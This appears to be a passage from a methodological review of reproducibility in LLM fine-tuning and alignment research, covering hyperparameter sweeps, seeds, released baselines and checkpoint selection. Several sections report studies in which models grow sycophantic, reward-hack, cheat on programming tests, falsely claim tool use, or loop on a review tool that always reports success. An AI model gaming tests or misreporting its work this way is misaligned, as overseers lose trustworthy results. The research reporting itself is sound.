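PiSSA leads LoRA by 4.9 points at the lowest learning rate in the table, but LoRA leads by 4.3 at the highest. When each method uses its best rate, the difference is 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. A paper that tested only one learning rate could accurately report a clear lead for either method, depending on the rate.

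PiSSA is no easier to tune than LoRA, at least in these data. The sensitivity measure can be applied here by treating the experiment's three batch sizes (16, 64 and 128) as tasks. LoRA's mean is 20.3 when the learning rate is tuned separately for each batch size and 19.4 with the best single rate. The corresponding means for PiSSA are 20.6 and 19.8. Both methods lose about 0.85 points with a single rate, so they are equally sensitive in this test, though they work best at different rates.

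Lee and colleagues attribute the different best learning rates to the curvature of the loss at the start of training. In one dimension, a loss of ½cx² has a slope of cx, so a step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηc. Repeated steps shrink x if η is below 2/c and make it grow if η is above, so ten times the curvature lowers the limit tenfold. On Qwen3 0.6B, PiSSA started with roughly ten times LoRA's curvature in the weights they examined, and its best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, so it is only a rough guide for optimisers such as Adam.

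All ten methods finished within 0.84 points of each other on Qwen3 0.6B. Chance alone could explain a spread that large. If runs there varied as much as the best runs on Gemma, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, the average scores of ten identical methods, each run three times, would typically span about 0.9 points. Results were similar on larger Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where the gaps between LoRA and four variants were at most 1.8 points.

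These experiments can't rule out small advantages for some variants. PiSSA was 1.7 points behind LoRA at a rank of 32 and 0.3 points ahead at 256, so some variants may suit particular ranks. Lee and colleagues kept the schedule and the placement of the matrices fixed. They also mention a newer variant, LoRA-One, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% after a full search over learning rates. Some variants may also preserve earlier abilities better, which accuracy on the trained task doesn't measure. But large gains reported at one learning rate are weak evidence that a variant is better than plain LoRA.

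This pattern appeared before language models of this kind. Lee and colleagues recall that Gábor Melis and colleagues re-examined two published improvements on the LSTM, an earlier type of network for text, and found that the gains came from careful tuning. With fair tuning, the standard LSTM did best.

### Seeds and evaluation settings in reasoning tests

Reasoning research has a similar problem because its tests are often very short. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examines how random seeds and evaluation settings affect reported progress in reasoning, and cites the 2017 warning by Henderson and colleagues.

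AIME 2024 has 30 problems. Suppose a model always solves ten of them, never solves another ten and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. Its average score is 50%, but the standard deviation of a single attempt's score is 5.3 points. Two attempts by the same model would often differ by more than the gain a paper claims for a new method. Averaging 32 attempts, as *VAPO* does, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 points.

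Repeated attempts reduce only the noise from sampling answers. Researchers need more training runs to find out whether a different seed would have produced an equally good model, and they need more problems because 30 are not representative of mathematics.

Evaluation settings can favour one method even when they are the same for all. A limit of 8,000 tokens per answer has little effect on a model that reasons briefly but cuts off one that has learned to reason for 12,000. The sampling temperature and the wording of the prompt can also favour one method. Researchers therefore need to report these settings and check whether the ranking of methods stays the same under reasonable changes to them.

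### Designing a fair comparison

Every method needs the same tuning budget. Researchers can measure that budget in runs, which favours methods that use more compute per run, or in total computing time, which favours methods that use less. Methods with many hyperparameters also need more runs to search their settings as thoroughly. Instead of choosing one budget, researchers can report each method's expected performance after different amounts of search. This needs no extra training if they have kept the results of all their runs.

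Suppose one method scores 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 with four settings, and another scores 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. Each method's result for a budget of two runs is the average of the better scores from every possible pair of its settings.

| Number of settings tried at random | Sensitive method | Steady method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The steady method is the better choice for someone who can do only one run, and the sensitive method is better for someone who can do two or more. Readers couldn't see this difference if each method were reported with a single number.

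The grid also has to include settings on both sides of each method's best one that give worse results. If the best value is at the edge, as it often was in the study by Spangher and colleagues, the search should continue in that direction. Tenfold steps are too coarse even when the best value is in the middle. The results from Lee and colleagues show what would have happened with only three learning rates per method, each ten times the one before.

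| Learning rates in the grid | LoRA's best score | PiSSA's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000011, 0.00011, 0.0011 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| 0.00002, 0.0002, 0.002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.000036, 0.00036, 0.0036 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| 0.000063, 0.00063, 0.0063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |

Both methods get three runs in every row, yet the results range from PiSSA leading by 3.1 points to LoRA leading by 1.4. In the second row, LoRA's best score comes from the middle of the grid, so the researchers would have no sign that it was three points below LoRA's peak. After a coarse search, each method needs its own finer search around its best value.

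Several seeds are necessary because luck partly determines which run in a sweep scores highest. If 27 settings are equally good and the noise in each measured win rate has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the highest of the 27 will be about 7 points above the true value on average. If a new method is swept this way and the baseline is run only once, the new method could appear 7 points better without being better. Equal tuning budgets inflate both scores by similar amounts, though the noisier method gains more.

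Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes the part of this bonus that comes from a lucky run. Extra seeds take a lot of compute for large models, so a sensible compromise is to search with one seed, then repeat only the best few settings for each method. Three repeats are enough to show that a method is very unstable, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about small differences. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points.

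Removing the part of the bonus that comes from lucky test prompts requires separate data. Researchers can choose the learning rate, the checkpoint and everything else on one set of prompts, then report results on another. Xu and colleagues chose their PPO checkpoints on validation data. Ahmadian and colleagues chose theirs by the reward on test prompts and reported win rates on the same prompts. Because they used a reward model to choose checkpoints and GPT-4 to judge wins, the resulting bias may be small, but a second set of prompts would have avoided it with almost no extra work.

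## Released baselines and what they are worth to alignment research

Tuning every method is expensive, so many researchers start from a baseline that someone else has tuned. Whether they can trust that baseline, or even rebuild it, depends on what its developers released.

### What a rebuild requires

The final model is enough for someone who only wants to test it, but retraining the baseline, changing one part of it or finding out why it behaves as it does requires much more than the final model.

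| Released item | What others can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Training data, after all filtering | Train on the same examples |
| Code, with library versions | Rule out known bugs or explain a different result |
| Full configuration | Repeat the run, or see which settings two methods don't share |
| Seeds, with results from several | Tell a real difference from a lucky run |
| Checkpoint from every stage | Find the stage at which a behaviour appears, or retrain one stage alone |
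| Training logs | See when a run went wrong, and whether the reported model comes from before or after |
| Evaluation code, prompts and judge | Compare a new score with the published one |
| The sweep and the selection rule | Judge how much the result depends on tuning, or tune another model the same way |

A dataset's name doesn't specify exactly which data a model was trained on. Dolci, the post-training data of Olmo 3, includes 2,152,112 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Mahadik and colleagues dropped every conversation with missing or invalid messages and trained on 1,944,341, almost 10% fewer. For DPO, they allowed 512 tokens for the prompt and 4,096 in total on the Dolci pairs, and 1,024 for the prompt and 2,048 in total on UltraFeedback. When a prompt was too long, the program cut its beginning. That is the default in TRL, the training library they used, so a paper that listed only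 non-default settings would omit it.

Library versions matter for a similar reason. Mahadik and colleagues ran SFT on their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model using DeepSpeed's ZeRO-2 mode, which spreads the optimiser's data over several GPUs, and added up gradients over 16 micro-batches. The DeepSpeed bug described earlier could affect such a run, depending on the library version and the offloading setting.

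Evaluation also involves hidden choices. The same team used each model's chat format for IFEval but presented the other static benchmarks as plain text. Its Elo evaluation samples answers at a temperature of 0.6, so evaluating the same model twice can give different ratings. Both of its judges have openly available weights, so others can run the identical judge years later, whereas a judge behind a company's API can change or disappear.

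### What existing releases contain

Two projects from 2023 set the pattern for released baselines, which later releases extended in different ways. AlpacaFarm, from Stanford, used language models in place of human labelers and supplied reference implementations of several methods, including PPO. Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook published training scripts and their configuration files, mainly for SFT followed by DPO.

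| Release | What others can use | How the developers chose settings |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation models by Huang and colleagues, 2024 | 36 models from all three stages, four seeds per size, training logs | One learning rate throughout, no sweep |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Training data and models, including the one after SFT | Tuned for its own models and data |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | Data, code and intermediate checkpoints | Several runs of each stage for each base model |
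| DPO sweep by Mahadik and colleagues, 2026 | Configurations, costs and benchmark scores for the whole sweep, but no model weights or cluster logs | 9 to 18 combinations per model, one seed each |

Each of these suits a different purpose. The summarisation models show how much results vary between seeds, and the DPO sweep shows how much they vary with the learning rate, but neither shows both. Olmo 3 is the most useful of the four for finding out where in training a behaviour arises, because its checkpoints come with the data and code that produced them. Other groups can also build on such a release. Mahadik and colleagues based their whole DPO sweep on Olmo 3's Dolci data, using Qwen and Llama models instead of Olmo's own.

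Olmo 3's developers still needed a measure for choosing among their repeated runs. Mahadik and colleagues name Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 among the recipes whose developers often relied on a fixed set of static benchmarks. This is a sensible way to build a capable model, but static benchmarks and chat can favour very different DPO settings. An alignment researcher who studies flattery or honesty in conversation may therefore inherit settings that were chosen for static benchmarks.

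### Training libraries

The choice of training library also affects a rebuild. TRL, from Hugging Face, covers SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO. Limozin and colleagues compared two others, OpenRLHF and verl. A configuration file written for one library doesn't fully specify a run in another, because each fills in missing settings with its own defaults.

Two libraries can also interfere with each other. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who developed the AlignTune toolkit, list this interference among the main obstacles to reproducible alignment research. Their example is Unsloth, a library that speeds up training and saves memory. Loading Unsloth replaces parts of Transformers, the Hugging Face library on which TRL also depends. A TRL run in the same program may then use Unsloth's routines even if nobody chose them. Two runs with identical configurations can therefore train differently if their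 programs load the libraries in different orders.

AlignTune puts both libraries behind one interface and one configuration format. If the user chooses TRL, AlignTune sets environment variables that block Unsloth's changes. It loads Unsloth only when the user asks for it. It accepts the choice as plain text because looking up the option in code could load Unsloth by accident.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues also object to scattering reward code across training programs, because this makes it hard to check what an experiment rewarded. AlignTune keeps 43 reward functions in a central registry and lets users combine them with explicit weights, for example 0.3 for length, 0.4 for sentiment and 0.3 for safety. Anyone reproducing such a run needs these weights as well as the learning rate.

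A common interface makes differences between libraries easier to measure, but it doesn't remove them. The toolkit's two backends don't have all the same features, and some algorithms run only in TRL. An error in the shared reward or evaluation code would affect both backends, so agreement between their results wouldn't rule out such an error.

### Finding the stage at which a behaviour appears

Alignment researchers often compare a pretrained model with the finished assistant made from it. This can show that post-training changed a behaviour, but not which part of post-training changed it.

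In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, for example, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether consistency training also strengthens bad behaviour. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples or wordings, usually with the model's own outputs as training labels. They first fine-tuned open models to have a known fault. For sycophancy, the training examples showed users proposing correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems and the model agreeing. The resulting models tended to agree with wrong answers as well. The researchers then applied seven consistency methods and measured the change in behaviour.

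Sycophancy usually got worse. It fell in only 25% of 174 runs, whereas reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell in 63% of runs. The starting model made a large difference. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the Llama 3.1 base models, compared with an average change of −0.2 points in their Instruct versions.

The evidence supports the claim that something in Meta's post-training strongly protects against this failure, but not Africa and Mani's more specific conclusion that RLHF does. Meta says it used several rounds of SFT and DPO and selected the best of several sampled answers. Any of these could be responsible, or the protection could come simply from answering in a chat format. Meta released the first and last models but none in between, so outsiders can't test the stages separately.

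The study is otherwise well controlled. It used five seeds for every model up to 20 billion parameters, though only one at 70 billion. In one control, models trained on a single response of their own to each prompt, without selection. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, whereas two of the consistency methods raised it by 4.2 and 7.8 points. Selection is therefore a more likely cause than training on self-generated text. But sycophancy also rose in another control that used an ordinary external reward model to choose among responses, so the problem may not be specific to consistency.

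Whether a method helps or harms may even depend on the starting model. Two of the seven methods train a model to respond to a leading prompt as it would to a neutral one. Earlier work had reported good results with them on ordinary aligned models, whose answers to neutral prompts are usually not sycophantic. In this study they raised sycophancy by 18.8 and 10.0 points. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic on the neutral prompts, so the methods trained them to reproduce sycophantic answers.

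A release with checkpoints from each training stage, such as Olmo 3, would allow a more precise experiment. Researchers could introduce the same fault into the pretrained model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, then apply the same consistency methods to each. The table shows two invented outcomes, given as percentage-point changes in sycophancy.

| Starting checkpoint | If SFT gives the protection | If DPO gives the protection |
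|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | +20 | +20 |
| After SFT | 0 | +20 |
| After DPO | 0 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 |

With five methods and five seeds, this would take 100 runs, compared with 602 in the original study. It would show which stage is responsible but not what within that stage causes the effect, because SFT changes the format, the data and the model's general behaviour at once. Separating these would require retraining the stage, for instance without examples in which the assistant corrects a user. Retraining requires the data and code as well as the checkpoints.

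#### What a developer can do with internal checkpoints

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly in general. For some experiments they used "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had trained without the usual safety data and which outsiders can't access.

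When OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice, the safety-trained and helpful-only versions became misaligned to a similar degree. When they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. A researcher with only one kind of starting model, or only one kind of training, would have missed this difference. The team suggests that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison with the same models because OpenAI hasn't released the helpful-only versions.

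Wang and colleagues also tracked how behaviour changed during a training run. One model in the o3-mini family learned to cheat on programming tests, and by the end it cheated about 80% of the time. A control model trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, and the team compared the two at the same training step. On questions that needed tools the models didn't have, the cheating model increasingly pretended to have used them, while the control did so less and less. Comparing only the final models would have shown a gap, but not that the control's training had reduced the deception.

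### Sixteen configurations with one seed each

Repeating every run with several seeds is often too expensive, so researchers sometimes vary the conditions instead. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions by searching for information. They combined four model sizes, two algorithms (PPO and GRPO) and two search systems into 16 configurations. They tuned each configuration until its reward improved steadily, then ran it with one seed.

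In ordinary use, the trained models refused harmful requests about as often as the instruction-tuned models they started from. Under a stress test, however, the safety of their search queries fell by up to almost 70 points on a 100-point scale.

Yang and colleagues argue that one seed should be enough because the result was consistent across all 16 configurations, the effects were large, and safety declined steadily over four checkpoints in 200 steps. They also had the models always choose the most probable token, so sampling noise couldn't affect the scores.

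These are good reasons to believe the main finding. If each run were equally likely to make a model safer or less safe, all 16 would make it less safe about once in 65,000 attempts. The true odds are less extreme because the runs share training data, starting models and a judge. The team also tuned the settings for reward rather than safety, so it is less likely to have selected settings that happened to produce the effect. Removing sampling noise makes the measurement of each trained model exact, but it doesn't show how a model trained with another seed would have scored.

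The design supports the comparison between algorithms less well. Safety fell further with GRPO than with PPO, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. But GRPO models could also search up to four times per question during training, while PPO models could search only twice, and GRPO's learning rate was half of PPO's. Either difference could have affected how the models search, and the effects are even harder to separate because each configuration was run with only one seed. Readers can see these differences only because the paper gives the full settings for both algorithms.

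The checkpoints show when safety declined during training, which more seeds would not. In two models trained with GRPO, search safety fell as question-answering accuracy rose, so the decline happened while the models were learning the task rather than in a late breakdown. However, the starting models were finished assistants from Alibaba and Meta, so the study can't show which earlier training stage created the safe behaviour that was lost.

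*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows that repeated runs are possible even with a large model if each run is short. The study trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests to see how learning to cheat affects its wider behaviour. It used four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition, each only 24 steps long. The study also trained a control on the same problems with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

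### Choosing a checkpoint from an unstable run

Reinforcement learning runs can collapse, and researchers then have to decide which checkpoint to report. In *Learning to Present* (2026), which trained a model to make slides, a run planned for 1,000 steps began to collapse around step 300. By then the model would take two useful actions and then spend its remaining 33 turns calling a review tool that always reported success. The researchers evaluated the checkpoint from step 200 instead.

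The researchers explained this choice openly, and it is a reasonable way to get a working model. But the evaluated model shows what the recipe achieves when someone who has seen the later collapse stops training after a fifth of the planned run. With another seed, the collapse may come earlier. The logs were also easy to misread, and the researchers first mistook the widely varying rewards at step 300 for healthy diversity.

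Fixing the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance leaves less room to pick a convenient result. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Wang and colleagues found that later checkpoints were more misaligned but also less coherent, so they used the latest checkpoint with under 5% incoherent answers and under 15% by a looser definition. This rule is clear and applies to all models alike, but it can select checkpoints from different models after different amounts of training. A model that stays coherent for longer also has longer to become misaligned. Scores for every checkpoint would also let readers compare the models after the same number of training steps.

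Such a rule can determine the conclusion. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, including harmless ones, some checkpoints had moderate to high misalignment scores. When they applied the coherence limits, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. They report both results and argue that the misalignment seen without the limits is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment. If they had released only the checkpoints that passed the limits, nobody else could have examined that effect.

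Logs need to include a measure of real performance as well as the training score. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose training score had reached about 0.50 by step 1,000, while its share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, and until shortly before then the training score alone would have suggested steady progress. The developers suspected that the length limit was cutting off responses, so they doubled it, but the second run also collapsed, at step 1,416. They concluded that the reward was at fault. The second collapse does make the length limit an unlikely cause, but confirming that the reward was responsible would take a run with a different reward.

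A single released run may also be unrepresentative. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studied world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. With identical code, five of eight seeds collapsed on one task while validation loss kept improving, but none collapsed on another task. An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation from one run that did not hold in others. The collapse rate doesn't carry over to language models, but the case shows that a falling loss in one run doesn't guarantee that the run succeeded or that other runs will behave the same way.

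### Objections to standard baselines

Tuned settings may be of little use for another model or dataset, as the failed transfers of DPO settings showed. Mahadik and colleagues recommend starting from published values and running a small new search over learning rate and β. The search procedure may carry over better than the values it finds. In their experiments, early checkpoints were generally a useful guide for both model families and both preference datasets, even where the best settings changed completely. A release that explains how its developers searched is therefore useful to more people than one that gives only the resulting settings.

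Baselines also go out of date. The Pythia models used for the summarisation work are already old, and some advice from 2023, such as never skipping SFT, no longer holds for newer pretrained models. Keeping an old baseline lets researchers compare their results with earlier papers, but they may end up improving on a method that nobody uses any more. They could link old and new results by running both the old and new recipes on a current model, provided the old code still works. It may not, since OpenAI's 2019 program ran only on particular hardware.

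A more serious objection is that small open pipelines may not represent how frontier models are trained. Africa and Mani found signs of this in their own study. At 70 billion parameters, consistency training removed emergent misalignment completely but increased reward hacking, which it had usually reduced in smaller models. They call these results exploratory because each comes from a single run. Companies also train on private data, with far more reinforcement learning and additional safety measures.

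Some findings hold across scales. Yang and colleagues saw the same loss of search safety in models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment first appeared in GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues cite later work that reproduced it in open models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Researchers can use an open pipeline to show that a failure is possible and to help locate its cause, but they have to test a company's model to measure how common or severe the failure is in that model.

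A shared baseline can spread a mistake, as happened with the faulty SFT setup that several papers on mixed-policy training took from one another. Relying on one model family carries a similar risk. In a survey of 13 systems for training models to use tools, Yang and colleagues found that 12 had trained Qwen 2.5 models. If that family has an unusual weakness or strength, much of the field could mistake it for a general result.

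The remedy is for someone to rebuild an important baseline with different code, and ideally on a different model family, because running the original code again would only reproduce the mistake. A detailed release makes this easier, since the people rebuilding the baseline can compare the two versions stage by stage and find where they differ.

### Releasing one setting or the whole sweep

One good setting is enough for many purposes. For example, a researcher who wants to hold the pipeline fixed while changing the pretraining data needs a working recipe with its data and code. But for a researcher with a different goal, the best setting may be one that the developers tried and never published. A full sweep lets others apply their own criterion to the same runs. It also shows whether nearby settings work about as well as the chosen one or much worse.

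Training and evaluation for the DPO sweep cost about $24,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, with evaluation accounting for 29%. This excludes SFT and any jobs that crashed or were cancelled, so the real cost was higher. Developers who search for a good setting have to pay for these runs anyway, and publishing the configurations and scores afterwards adds very little to the cost.

Mahadik and colleagues did not release the model weights because they lacked the storage. They trained Qwen models on Dolci in 70 runs and saved about 11 checkpoints per run. At two bytes per parameter, all of these checkpoints would take up roughly 10 terabytes, and the 70 final models alone would need about 0.9 terabytes.

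The missing weights matter particularly for alignment research because the published scores cover eleven benchmarks, none of which directly measures sycophancy or reward hacking. Someone who wants to know whether a low β makes a model more sycophantic would have to retrain the models. Releasing the final weights of the best, middle and worst runs at each size would allow a first test with a fraction of the storage a full release would need.

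A sweep also needs an explanation of how its developers used it. Before their DPO runs, Mahadik and colleagues tried five SFT learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0005. The highest was consistently poor, but no moderate rate was best at every model size. They sensibly used 0.00003 for all sizes, because choosing a separate rate for each would have made it harder to distinguish the effects of model size from those of SFT. Without this explanation, a reader might assume that 0.00003 was the best rate at 14 billion parameters, which they never claimed.

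Whether a large sweep is worth paying for depends on how many people will use exactly that model and data. The 17 DPO runs of the 14-billion-parameter model cost about $5,600 to train. The cheaper search described earlier would cost each group about $1,350, so five groups working separately would spend more than the full sweep cost. If each group used a different dataset, though, it would still need its own search, and the published sweep would save it only part of the work.
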